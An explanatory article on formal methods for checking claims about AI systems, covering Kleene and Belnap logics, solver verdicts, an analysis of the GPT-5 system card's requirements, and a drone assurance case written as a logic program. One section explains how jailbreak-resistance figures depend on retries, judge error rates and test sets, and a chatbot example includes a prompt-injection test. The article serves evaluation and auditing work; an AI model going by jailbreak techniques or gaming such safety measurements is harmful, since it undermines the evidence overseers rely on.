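# Formal methods for checking whether claims about AI systems are supported by evidence

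## Claims, evidence and verdicts beyond true and false

Formal methods are techniques for describing a system mathematically and working out, by fixed rules, what follows from the description. Engineers have long used them on computer chips, railway signalling and flight software. Researchers now also apply them to claims about AI systems, such as that a model passed its safety tests or that a person approves everything an agent sends. Buyers see such claims in procurement paperwork, and auditors and regulators may see them again after something has gone wrong.

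A claim is a statement about an AI system that can be true or false once its scope and terms are fixed. Evidence is anything offered for or against a claim, such as records, test results, proofs or expert judgements. The first step in checking a claim formally is formalisation, which means rewriting the claim in a language with exact syntax and meaning. A program then compares the rewritten claim with the evidence and produces a verdict.

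Evidence about AI systems is often incomplete, and sometimes two pieces of it conflict. A program that can only return yes or no will mislead in both cases, so many methods use three verdicts (supported, contradicted and undetermined). Some add a fourth, conflicting, for a claim with evidence on both sides.

### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose a bank states on its website that "our chatbot passed all its required safety tests before release". Nobody can check this claim as it stands, because it doesn't specify which version the bank means, who required the tests or what counts as passing.

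*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) defines a claim as auditable when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Zhao adapts this list from financial and assurance auditing, where practitioners check before taking a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. All four have to be specified before anyone looks at the records, or the claim can be changed to fit them.

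For the chatbot, the bank might settle on the following:

- **Policy:** release policy, version 3, which requires three tests. The privacy test checks that the chatbot does not reveal another customer's data, the injection test that it ignores instructions hidden in a pasted document, and the advice test that it gives no investment advice.
- **Scope:** chatbot version 4.2, released on 1 June.
- **Records:** the results database, which the testing team writes, and the release log, which the operations team writes.
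- **Decision rule:** a pass on all three tests before the release date supports the claim, and a fail on any of them contradicts it. Anything else leaves it undetermined.

A customer may have taken the original sentence to mean that the chatbot is safe, whereas the checkable version covers only three tests and one release. Zhao finds the same narrowing in a worked example of a claim about an agent, and it is hard to see how any formalisation could avoid it.

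Next comes the formula. In words close to logical notation it reads:

*For every test t: if t is required, then version 4.2 passed t before release.*

Since the policy lists exactly three tests, this means "privacy and injection and advice", where each word stands for the statement that version 4.2 passed that test before 1 June. Logicians write ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", so the formula is privacy ∧ injection ∧ advice.

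Someone then has to turn the records into facts that the formula can use. A database row might give a score of 97 out of 100 on the privacy test on 12 May for a system labelled "4.2-rc1". To turn that row into the fact "privacy", someone must apply the policy's pass mark and decide that the release candidate counts as the same system as the released version. Neither step is a matter of logic, and a mistake in either carries through the later steps undetected. A program can then derive the verdict from the facts.

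### Authentic, valid, faithful

A verdict can go wrong in three places, and people easily take success in one of them for success in all.

The evidence may be inauthentic or incomplete. A digital signature on the results database can show that nobody changed a row after the testing team signed it, but not that the test was a good one or that the team entered every result. Zhao distinguishes integrity (nobody altered the entries) from completeness (no entry is missing), and notes that auditing standards similarly distinguish showing that recorded events happened from showing that every event was recorded.

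The conclusion may not follow from the evidence. Formal methods are most useful here because a computer can determine whether it follows, often with certainty.

Finally, the formula may not match what the claim meant. If the person writing it leaves out "before release", a test that the chatbot passed in July will count towards a release in June, even though the program derives the verdict correctly from the formula. No program can rule this out, because the original claim is in ordinary language, so a person has to compare the two.

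### Entailment and solvers

In logic, a claim follows from, or is entailed by, a set of facts when it is true in every possible situation where all the facts are true. The facts "privacy", "injection" and "advice" together entail the chatbot claim. Without "advice", the other two do not entail it, since the chatbot could have failed the advice test.

Programs usually establish entailment by assuming the claim is false and looking for a contradiction. Fitting describes one such procedure, a branching tree of assumptions called a tableau, in *Kleene's Three Valued Logics and Their Children*. The procedure splits the initial assumption into cases and closes any branch on which some statement would have to be both true and false. For the chatbot, the assumption "not all three tests were passes" splits into three branches, one for each test the chatbot might have failed. With three passes on file,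 each branch contradicts a recorded pass and closes, so the claim follows. With no advice result on file, the third branch stays open, and the claim does not follow because the chatbot could have passed privacy and injection but failed advice.

A solver is a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together. It returns *satisfiable* when they can, usually with an example of a situation that makes them true, and *unsatisfiable* when they cannot. It may also return *unknown* if it runs out of time or memory, or if its methods cannot decide the formulas. To reach a verdict on a claim, one runs the solver twice, first on the facts and the denial of the claim, then on the facts and the claim.

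| Facts + denial of the claim | Facts + the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | supported |
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | contradicted |
| satisfiable | satisfiable | undetermined |
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | the facts contradict one another |

A solver's "unknown" differs from "undetermined". A claim is undetermined when the computation has finished and the evidence doesn't settle the claim, so the remedy is more evidence. If the solver returns "unknown", the evidence may already be sufficient, and the remedy is more computing time or a simpler formula. When a report labels both results "inconclusive", readers can't tell whether to ask for more evidence or another solver run.

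The bottom row of the table covers facts that contradict each other. Suppose the database records a pass on the privacy test, a contractor's report records a fail on the same test, and someone enters both as facts. They cannot both be true, so in classical logic every statement follows from them, including statements about the other two tests. A checker that ran only the query in the left-hand column would print "supported" for any claim.

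### Kleene's logic: calculating with a gap

The logician Stephen Kleene devised a three-valued logic that handles missing results by calculating with them directly. Alongside true (T) and false (F) it has a third value, U. Kleene thought of it as undefined or undetermined, Fitting notes, and did not mean it as a probability of one half. The rules for combining the values are these:

| and | T | U | F |
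|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | T | U | F |
| **U** | U | U | F |
| **F** | F | F | F |

| or | T | U | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | T | T | T |
| **U** | T | U | U |
| **F** | T | U | F |

| p | not p |
|---|---|
| T | F |
| U | U |
| F | T |

If the values are ranked F, U, T from worst to best, "and" returns the worse of its two inputs and "or" returns the better.

If the chatbot's three results are pass, pass and missing, the claim is undetermined, because T ∧ T = T and T ∧ U = U. If they are pass, fail and missing, the claim is contradicted, because T ∧ F = F and F ∧ U = F, and finding the missing result would not change the verdict. Matheu, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis*, use the same shortcut in robot control, where U also covers a run that is still too short to settle its rule.

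The University of Strathclyde's *CS208 Logic & Algorithms* explains that the database language SQL also works with three values and uses NULL to mark missing or unknown information. A query for every test whose result is not "pass" returns the failed tests but omits those with a NULL result, because comparing NULL with "pass" gives unknown, and SQL returns only the rows for which the condition is true. An auditor could therefore mistake an empty list for a clean record when some results are missing.

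A check based on Kleene's tables is sound, meaning that it never returns supported for a false claim or contradicted for a true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* states the underlying result: whenever the tables give T or F to a formula, every way of filling its gaps with T or F gives the same answer. A later record can therefore turn U into T or F but can never turn T into F or F into T. Soundness covers only the step from facts to verdict, so a forged pass still produces a wrong answer. It is also easy to achieve, since a program that printed "undetermined" every time would be sound. A check should therefore also be judged by how often it returns supported or contradicted when the evidence would allow it.

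Kleene's tables have a known weakness. Let p be "the advice test was a pass", with the result missing. Then p and ¬p are both U, so "p or not p" is also U, even though it is true whatever the missing result is. Moriguchi and Takahashi (2019), in *Compiling Arguments in an Argumentation Framework into Three-valued Logical Expressions*, prove more generally that a formula built only from variables, "and", "or" and "not" is unknown whenever all its variables are unknown. Therefore, no such formula is true by its form alone in this logic.

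No company publishes a claim of the form "it passed or it did not". The weakness does show up, however, in rules with two branches. Suppose the bank's policy calls for a summary on the website if the advice test was a pass and a warning if it was not, and suppose the bank, having lost the result, published both. It has kept the rule either way. Write s for "the bank published the summary" and w for "the bank published the warning", both T. One way to formalise the rule is:

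*(¬p ∨ s) ∧ (p ∨ w)*

Each bracket contains a T, so the whole comes out T. Another is:

*(p ∧ s) ∨ (¬p ∧ w)*

Here each bracket is U ∧ T = U, so the whole formula is U. The two formulas agree in every situation without gaps, and a lawyer would regard them as the same rule, but the verdict from Kleene's tables depends on which one the programmer wrote. Both answers are sound, but the second is weaker than the evidence allows.

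The remedy is to consider every possible filling instead of combining U with U. A formula counts as true if it is true under every filling, a method philosophers call supervaluation. "P or not p" then comes out true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and so does every other law of classical logic. The pair of solver queries described earlier does the same thing, because a solver looks for any filling that would make the claim fail. This can take more computation than the tables, which need only a single pass through the formula. A claim with 20 gaps has 2²⁰ fillings, about a million, and although solvers avoid trying them one at a time, they can still return "unknown". The value of a formula also no longer depends only on the values of its parts. For example, "p or not p" is true and "p or p" is not, even though both join two unknowns with "or".

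### Belnap's logic: calculating with a conflict

Kleene's logic cannot represent the privacy test that the database records as a pass and the contractor's report records as a fail. Nuel Belnap took up this problem in *How a computer should think* (1977), building on earlier work by Michael Dunn. He imagined a computer answering questions from a database that may contain contradictions as well as gaps. Antunes and Rodrigues (2024), in *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic*, explain that Belnap read "true" and "false" as "told true" and "told false", and treated the two as independent, so the computer can be told both that a claim is true and that it is false.

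That gives four values. Each is a pair of yes-or-no entries, one for evidence in favour and one for evidence against:

| Value | Evidence for | Evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | no | supported |
| False | no | yes | contradicted |
| Neither | no | no | undetermined |
| Both | yes | yes | conflicting |

*Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science* (Jakl, 2025) gives rules for combining the pairs, so there is no need to memorise a table of 16 entries. There is evidence for "p and q" when there is evidence for both p and q, and evidence against it when there is evidence against at least one of them. There is evidence for "p or q" when there is evidence for at least one of them, and evidence against it when there is evidence against both. "Not" swaps the two entries in a pair. If the value "both" never occurs, the results are the same as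 in Kleene's three-valued logic.

Belnap also saw that the four values have two natural orderings. The truth ordering runs from false up to true, with "both" and "neither" in between and unranked against each other. The information ordering runs from "neither" (no information) up to "both" (too much), with true and false in between. New evidence can only move a claim up the information ordering.

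It is easy to lose track of which ordering is in use. Kato (2026), in *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, grades the moves open to parties in a dispute as definite, credible or merely possible. An earlier wording admitted a move to a grade if the move's value was at least as high in the truth ordering as the value for that grade. Because "both" and "neither" are not comparable in that ordering, some moves would have been credible without being possible. The computer code had always used a different definition, which lists the acceptable values for each grade, and the proof-checking program Lean had verified the results for the code. Kato corrected the text to match the code, and the proof remained valid.

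A strange result in Belnap's logic is that joining a conflict and a gap with "and" gives false. Suppose the privacy test is "both" and the advice test is "neither". There is no evidence for "privacy and advice", because there is none for advice. There is evidence against it, because the contractor's report counts against privacy. A claim with evidence against it and none for it has the value false, so "both and neither" equals false. Kato verified this result in Lean and describes it as resolving the two kinds of ambiguity pessimistically.

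The verdict "contradicted" is a defensible summary of the file, but it can be wrong about the chatbot. If the contractor made a mistake and the lost advice result was a pass, then the chatbot did pass both tests, and the check has returned "contradicted" for a true claim. Belnap's tables are therefore not sound in the way that Kleene's are. Their "false" is not final either, because if the advice result turns up and is a pass, the value changes from "false" to "both". The opposite error is probably more dangerous in practice. "Both or neither" equals "true", so the claim that the chatbot passed at least one of the two tests would be marked "supported" because of a single disputed result. Reports that use these tables should list the conflicts and gaps behind each verdict.

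There is another way to treat several sources, which is to put the whole claim to each of them. Ciucci and Dubois (2019), in *A capacity-based framework encompassing Belnap–Dunn logic for reasoning about multisource information*, call a statement supported if at least one source implies it and no source implies its denial, and conflicting if some source implies each. Their example has three sources and three statements, which could just as well be the chatbot's tests:

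- Source 1: at least one of privacy and advice was a pass, and injection was a fail.
- Source 2: privacy was a fail, and injection and advice had the same result.
- Source 3: privacy and injection were both passes.

Privacy and injection are each in dispute, and no source settles advice. Both methods find conflicting evidence on "privacy and injection", but they differ on "privacy or injection". Belnap's tables give it the value "both" because each of its parts has that value. Ciucci and Dubois count the statement as supported, since source 3 implies it and no source denies it. Source 2 denies privacy and source 1 denies injection, but neither denies both. The tables include an objection that no source made because they keep only a summary of what the sources said about each test.

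In *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values*, Didier Dubois had earlier raised the more basic objection that Belnap's logic confuses truth values with states of information. Wansing and Belnap replied in *Generalized truth values* (2010). Dubois's distinction is useful for checking claims, whatever one makes of the wider dispute. The chatbot either passed the privacy test or did not, so "both" and "neither" describe the evidence in the bank's file. Verdict words such as "supported" and "conflicting" make that clearer than "true" and "both" do.

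In Belnap's logic, a premise or conclusion is acceptable if its value is "true" or "both", so a claim still counts as established when there is a serious recorded objection to it. *The Value of the One Value*, an interview with Belnap, discusses a variant by Andreas Pietz and Umberto Rivieccio in which only "true" is acceptable. The stricter standard seems better suited to an audit, but under it, as in classical logic, any conclusion follows from contradictory premises.

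### What a blank means

The remaining decision is how to treat a missing entry. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever is not on record counts as false. A traveller who finds no 3 a.m. train in the timetable reasons this way, and correctly concludes that no such train runs, because timetables list every train.

Suppose a bank's results database shows that its chatbot passed the privacy and advice tests but has no entry for injection. If any statement not on record counts as false, then "injection was a pass" counts as false, and the claim that the chatbot passed all its tests is contradicted. But "injection was a fail" also counts as false, so the claim that the chatbot failed none of its tests is supported. The bank could turn a bad verdict into a good one by publishing the second claim instead of the first, without running another test. If the missing result is treated as unknown,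 both claims are undetermined.

The case for leaving a statement open when no source has affirmed it is that the sources may not have denied it either. Antunes and Rodrigues point out that a statement in Belnap's database may be unaffirmed because no source has any information about it. Kato applies the same reasoning to opponents in a conflict, where a two-valued model merges "B will not act" with "we do not know whether B will act", and the difference matters to anyone deciding what to do next.

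Still, an auditor who always treated missing entries as inconclusive could never find that a bank had skipped a test. Under Zhao's rule, a missing entry counts as a violation only when the record that should contain it is complete for the period in question. The bank's results database cannot establish its own completeness, even if it is signed, because a signature protects only the entries that exist. Zhao shows that a record written only by the audited party cannot prove that nothing is missing, and *Record Sufficiency* (2026) also relies on this result. A second record kept by someone else might provide that proof. If every test has to run on an outside supplier's computers, and the supplier's billing log shows no injection test for version 4.2 before 1 June, then the missing entry in the bank's database means that the bank did not run the test before that date, and the claim is contradicted.

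Some programming languages leave this decision to the person who writes the rules. Answer set programming, a language for logic programs, has two kinds of negation, called default and classical in *Implementing Belnap-Logical Conflation and Implication Operators in Answer Set Programming* (Han, 2020). Default negation of a statement holds whenever the program cannot derive the statement, while classical negation holds only when the program can derive its denial. The two differ by a single symbol in the code, and a rule that uses default negation where it needs classical negation can treat a lost file as a failed test.

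## The GPT-5 system card: turning published claims into checkable ones

Unlike the bank, which could decide what its chatbot claim meant before anyone checked it, outsiders checking an AI company's safety claims have to work with the published wording. Many of these claims appear in system cards, the reports in which developers describe a new model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) runs to about 60 pages and covers a family of models, mainly gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, and gpt-5-main, which answers quickly.

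### From 74 claims to 22 requirements

*Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) infers from the card the requirements that OpenAI seemed to be trying to meet. Two annotators, one from AI safety and one from machine learning, marked every statement about what a model can or cannot do, or about a threat that OpenAI had mitigated. They then wrote down the requirement behind each claim. A third expert reviewed the claims with them in about ten hours of meetings over three weeks, and later helped to merge similar requirements and tidy the wording. This process produced 74 claims and 22 requirements, with each requirement written in the standard engineering form "GPT-5 shall...".

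Of the 74 claims, 29 bear on a single requirement about chemical and biological capabilities, while fairness and multilingual support have one claim each. Seven claims each support the same eight requirements, so a fault in the test behind one of those claims could weaken eight conclusions.

A low count doesn't always mean weak evidence. For the multilingual claim, OpenAI had professionals translate MMLU, a standard question set, into 13 languages, which is a fairly well-specified test. The entire fairness requirement is "GPT-5 shall be fair". Khuu and colleagues object that OpenAI names a benchmark and reports its results without defining fairness.

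They also criticise a requirement that GPT-5 "include ongoing research and evaluation" of emotional dependency and distress among users. The requirement describes work that OpenAI intends to do, with no amount or deadline, and they found no evidence for it in the card. A later OpenAI addendum reports scores on a test of emotional reliance, which is evidence of some research, but the requirement still doesn't specify how much would be enough.

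A check of either requirement would return "undetermined" because the wording is vague, not because a test result is missing, as in the bank's file. Finding the lost result could settle the bank's claim, but no test result can settle whether GPT-5 is fair until someone decides which groups and kinds of treatment count, and how large a difference is unfair. The requirement needs more precise wording, and collecting more evidence before then may waste effort.

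Much of this coding depends on judgement. Where OpenAI left a term undefined, the annotators supplied a definition, such as Wikipedia's for "sycophantic behavior". At least two of their requirements fit the card badly. One requires GPT-5 to have "little to no" chemical or biological capabilities, but OpenAI treats gpt-5-thinking as highly capable in that area as a precaution, and reports that every model in one virology test beat the median expert. A checker given this requirement could return "contradicted" for something OpenAI never claimed. Another requires GPT-5 to "maximize" its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope, although OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a risk and reports that the model stayed below its threshold for high capability. Khuu and colleagues published the original text behind each claim, so other researchers can dispute these choices, but they do not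 report how often the first two annotators agreed.

### Drawing the argument behind a claim

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument separates a claim from its grounds (the facts offered for it) and its warrant (the general rule that justifies inferring the claim from those facts). People often leave the warrant unstated. A policymakers' guide from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, draws similar distinctions with three questions about any AI claim: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and does the test support the claim?

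Khuu and colleagues drew the arguments in the GPT-5 card as justification diagrams, a format that Thomas Polacsek derived from Toulmin's model in 2016. A diagram has a conclusion at the top, one or more strategies beneath it, and evidence beneath each strategy. If the evidence is missing, the strategy has no support and nobody can reach the conclusion. Their diagram for fairness has only three boxes:

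- **Conclusion:** GPT-5 is fair.
- **Strategy:** benchmark the models for bias.
- **Evidence:** the result on BBQ, a set of questions that tests for social bias.

In Toulmin's terms, the conclusion is the claim and the BBQ result is the grounds. The strategy takes the place of the warrant, but it names an activity rather than a rule. A full warrant might read "any model that scores at least 90% on BBQ is fair". Writing it out makes its weaknesses easy to see. OpenAI states no pass mark, and Khuu and colleagues cite research showing that BBQ needed additional questions to cover biases specific to Korea. The diagram also requires only that a result exists, so a terrible score would satisfy it as well as a good one. OpenAI reports in the card that gpt-5-thinking did about as well as its predecessor o3 on questions with no correct answer, and slightly worse on questions whose answer was in the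 text.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, by Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), separates descriptive claims, such as a score on a benchmark, from normative ones, such as that a model is safe enough. A BBQ score is descriptive, while "GPT-5 is fair" is normative. A solver can derive the second from the first if someone adds a premise linking them, called a warrant, but it cannot determine whether the warrant is reasonable.

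The diagrams are more informative for larger arguments. Khuu and colleagues split the chemical and biological requirement into two branches and found that half of its evidence concerned safeguards, such as filters around the model. Besides those safeguards, the chemical branch had only one threshold assessment, while the biological branch had three further strategies. OpenAI explains the imbalance by saying that it considers biological threats potentially more severe and uses those tests as indicators for the whole category. This explanation is also a warrant, which a chemist might well dispute.

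### How many public claims can an outsider check?

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury asked whether outsiders could validate companies' claims using only what the companies released with them. The audit covered 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and scored each on a six-field reproducibility rubric. Only about 13 claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the evaluation context.

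Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and the sample is small. Even if the 61 claims had been drawn at random from all such claims, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 13% and 33%. In a larger study, *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims from model cards on the Hugging Face website and from reports by HELM, a benchmarking project. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims well supported, but only 26.3% of those about safety. The two studies graded different documents on different scales, so the gap between their results doesn't show that one group of developers is more open than another. Both suggest that most public safety claims can't be formalised until someone fills in missing details.

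### "More resistant to jailbreaks than previous models"

Nine of the 22 requirements from the GPT-5 card compare the model with its predecessors, and one of those concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI words this comparison cautiously, describing gpt-5-thinking as "on par with" o3 and gpt-5-main as "close to parity" with GPT-4o. Stronger wording is common elsewhere. In 2026, for example, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol". A sentence like "GPT-5 is more resistant to jailbreaks than previous models" can be true or false only once someone specifies at least the version, the test set, the measure and the margin.

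GPT-5 is a system in which a router sends each question to one of several models, and those models change. In an addendum to the system card, OpenAI reports that the August version of GPT-5 scored 0.273 on a mental health test and the October version scored 0.926. The older models can change too. OpenAI notes that it tested the latest versions of models still in service, such as o3, so their scores may differ slightly from those published at launch. The claim therefore needs to give dated versions of both GPT-5 and the older model it is compared with.

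OpenAI named its jailbreak test StrongReject after the benchmark in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024). The paper explains that a benchmark needs both a set of forbidden prompts and a method for scoring the responses. OpenAI inserts known jailbreaks into prompts from its own refusal test and scores the responses with its own graders, so an outsider who ran the public benchmark would be running a different test.

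How resistant a model looks also depends on how many times testers try each prompt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that gave one attack method 392 tries per prompt and a rival method only one. A prompt that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

Then there is the judge, usually another AI model, that decides whether each attack succeeded. Suppose a fraction α of attacks really succeed. If the judge recognises a share TPR (the true positive rate) of the real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR (the false positive rate) of the failures, the success rate it reports will on average be

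*TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).*

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally vulnerable, with α = 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The judge could reach that accuracy by recognising 76% of successes and wrongly flagging 16% of failures on system A, and by recognising 90% of successes and wrongly flagging 30% of failures on system B. It would then report 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B, making B look much less safe although only the judge's errors differ.

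If the judge has the same error rates on both systems, its errors shrink the measured gap but don't change the order, provided it flags real successes more often than failures. Equal error rates may not hold for GPT-5, because OpenAI trained o3 to refuse harmful requests but trained GPT-5 to help as much as it safely can, and a judge could find partial answers harder to classify than refusals. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The highest agreement with the human labels was 92.3% on one set and 95.2% on the other. OpenAI's graders may do better on OpenAI's prompts, but OpenAI doesn't report their error rate with its jailbreak results.

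The margin matters because the scores in the card are so close. Each figure below is the share of responses that the graders did not find unsafe:

| Type of prompt | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.937 |
| Violence | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Abuse, disinformation, hate | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Sexual content | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.961 |

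On the first row, gpt-5-thinking beats o3 by one percentage point. One could also say that it failed a third as often, since unsafe responses fell from 1.5% to 0.5%. Both descriptions are accurate, and a claim with a margin has to specify which one it uses. With these choices made, the sentence becomes a formula such as "for every type of prompt c, the score of gpt-5-thinking on c is higher than the score of o3 on c", and the table settles it. Other choices give other verdicts:

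| Reading of the claim | Verdict on the published scores |
|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking scored higher than o3 on every type of prompt | supported |
| gpt-5-thinking beat o3 by more than one point on every type | contradicted |
| gpt-5-main scored higher than GPT-4o on every type | contradicted |
| gpt-5-main was at most one point below GPT-4o on every type | supported |
| gpt-5-thinking resists jailbreaks outside OpenAI's test better than o3 | undetermined |

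Supervaluation works for vague words as well as for missing results. A checker can test every reasonable reading of the sentence and return "supported" only if all of them are true. Here the readings give different results, so the original sentence is undetermined even though the table settles four of the five readings.

A claim that one model scores higher than another holds under more interpretations when the gap is larger. OpenAI reports that, on its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI identifies both models and the type of attack, and the claim that Astra refused more would hold for any minimum difference a reader required, up to 32 points. An outsider would still need the prompts and the scoring rules to repeat the comparison.

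### Evidence the public cannot see

A company may have good reasons to keep such material private. The card omits some of OpenAI's defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or document) because attackers could use the details. So when an outsider finds a claim undetermined, the company may still hold records that would settle it. Chaudhury's 21% measures what developers disclosed, and many of the other claims may be true.

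*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) gives a document two ratings, one for how well it sets out a claim and another for how much confidence the evidence deserves. A clearly written card can score high on the first and low on the second. A company gets little or no credit for evidence it doesn't mention, but it can get partial credit if it explains what it has withheld and why. This seems a sensible way to rate documents, but applying a low score to the model itself would be a mistake, because that would treat unpublished evidence as if it did not exist.

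Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to tie the strength of a safety claim to reviewers' access to the evidence. If the material is safe to publish, authors would have to release enough for anyone to rerun the test. If it is too dangerous to publish, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine it. If even that is impossible, authors could report the result as context but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. Under these rules, OpenAI could keep its jailbreak prompts secret and still publish the comparison with o3, as long as reviewers could inspect the prompts, the graders and the exact versions of both models.

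## A drone's assurance case translated into a logic program

Readers of OpenAI's system card had to reconstruct the argument behind "GPT-5 is fair". In some safety-critical industries, developers must instead provide an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property such as safety. *Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023) gives the example of an air traffic control system whose assurance case may exceed 500 pages and cite 400 other documents. Most of the text in an assurance case is ordinary prose, so people have to read it to find gaps and contradictions.

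In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) translated one such case into a logic program so that a computer could do some of this work. The case is an argument that ArduCopter, a drone running open-source autopilot software, can fly surveillance missions on its own while meeting safety and security standards. The translation is part of CLARISSA, a set of tools that Honeywell and its partners developed with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

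### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The ArduCopter case follows a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). A case has four main parts:

- **Claims** assert that something has a property, for example that the ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment. Large claims rest on smaller sub-claims.
- **Evidence** consists of test reports, analyses and other documents that establish facts about the system.
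- **Arguments** connect sub-claims and evidence to the claim above them. A side claim can record why the step is justified.
- **Defeaters** record doubts about a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence.

Near the top of the ArduCopter case, the argument splits into three parts, one for each property the drone's software must satisfy. The specification must match what people want from the drone (intent), the software must match the specification (correctness), and anything in the software beyond the specification must do no unacceptable harm (innocuity).

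In Assurance 2.0, authors should make most steps deductive, meaning that a claim must be true if its sub-claims are. Any remaining uncertainty is then in the evidence and the defeaters, where a reviewer can find it. Murugesan and colleagues, including Bloomfield and Rushby, hold that no single number can express how much confidence a case deserves.

Defeaters come in two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a record of the drone crashing in light wind. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't establish the claim, such as the discovery that nobody tested the drone in wind. Under *Assurance 2.0*, a defeater stays open until someone defeats it, either by showing that the doubt is unfounded or by changing the system or the case. The method also encourages authors to build a countercase, which argues for the opposite of the top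 claim, because people arguing for their own system tend to read the evidence generously.

### Object, property and environment

To translate the case, an author breaks each statement into an object, a property and an environment. In the fitness claim, the object is "ArduCopter software", the property is "fit for purpose" and the environment is "intended environment". The author enters these next to the original sentence in ASCE, a program for editing assurance cases. A language model can suggest the entries, though Murugesan and colleagues describe this support as limited.

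One example of why the environment matters is an argument that Tim, a college student, is a safe driver who can take a teenager to a football game. If Tim's driving licence comes from a different state, the evidence may not apply where the trip takes place. The case is also flawed because a testimonial praising Tim's driving mentions a minor accident, which contradicts the sub-claim that he has had none, and because the case doesn't address the condition of his car.

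Filling in the fields can also expose an ambiguity. "The high-level and low-level requirements are consistent" could mean that the two sets agree with each other or that each is internally consistent. ASCE requires the author to choose whether a property applies to all the objects together, to each separately, or only to a particular one.

A plugin then exports the case as an answer set program. Arguments become rules, evidence becomes facts, and the top claim becomes a query, a statement that the computer tries to derive. The rule for the fitness claim is roughly that the software is fit for purpose if it has the three overarching properties and the side claim about using those properties to show compliance also holds.

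An item of evidence normally becomes a fact because an author entered it. The export includes the supporting document's name and address, but no step of the translation reads the document. If a test report is wrong, the query will still succeed.

### A rule set small enough to read

The real export is too long to follow by eye, but a simplified version shows how it works. Here X stands for any object and E for any environment:

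```
fit(X, E)      if  intent(X, E) and correct(X, E) and innocuous(X, E)
correct(X, E)  if  passed_tests(X, E) and not doubt(X, E)

intent(software, outdoors)
innocuous(software, outdoors)
passed_tests(software, outdoors)
```

The first two lines are rules and the other three are facts. The query is *fit(software, outdoors)*. Murugesan and colleagues use a reasoner called s(CASP), which works backwards from the query. To derive *fit*, it needs *intent*, *correct* and *innocuous*. *Intent* and *innocuous* are among the facts. For *correct*, it uses the second rule, finds that the software passed its tests, and searches for a way to derive *doubt*. It finds none, so *not doubt* holds and the query succeeds. The reasoner then prints these steps as a readable tree.

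Small changes to the facts produce the failures that a reviewer would want to know about:

- **Missing support.** Without the *innocuous* fact, the query fails. Running the opposite query, that the software is not fit, then gives the reason, which is that nothing in the case establishes innocuity.
- **Evidence from the wrong environment.** If the tests took place in a simulator, the fact becomes *passed_tests(software, simulator)*. The rule needs the same E throughout, so the simulator result does not support a claim about flying outdoors.
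- **Inconsistency.** An author can add a rule that no object may have two particular properties at once, such as "has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks". The reasoner reports any object for which the case asserts both.

The second check is easier in the simplified version than in the real export. The exported rule for the fitness claim lists each sub-claim with whatever environment its author entered, so the rule alone does not seem to require the environments to match. ASCE checks environments when a case uses a "theory", a reusable piece of argument with blanks for the object and the environment. Each blank accepts only certain types of entry, and s(CASP) tests whether the author's entry is one of those types. Where a case doesn't use a theory, someone would have to write a consistency rule to catch the mismatch.

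### How adding a defeater withdraws a conclusion

Suppose a reviewer notices that all the outdoor tests took place on calm days, and adds two lines:

```
doubt(X, E)  if  no_gust_tests(X, E)
no_gust_tests(software, outdoors)
```

The reasoner can now derive *doubt*, so *not doubt* fails, and it can no longer derive *correct* or, therefore, *fit*. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic because adding a fact can remove a conclusion even when all the original facts remain. In classical logic, an extra premise never removes a conclusion. In Kleene's tables, a later record can change an unknown value to true or false, but cannot change a value that is already true or false.

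The verdict on the fitness claim changes from supported to undetermined. It does not become contradicted, because a missing gust test is not evidence that the drone handles gusts badly. If the team runs the tests successfully and deletes the second line, the verdict returns to supported.

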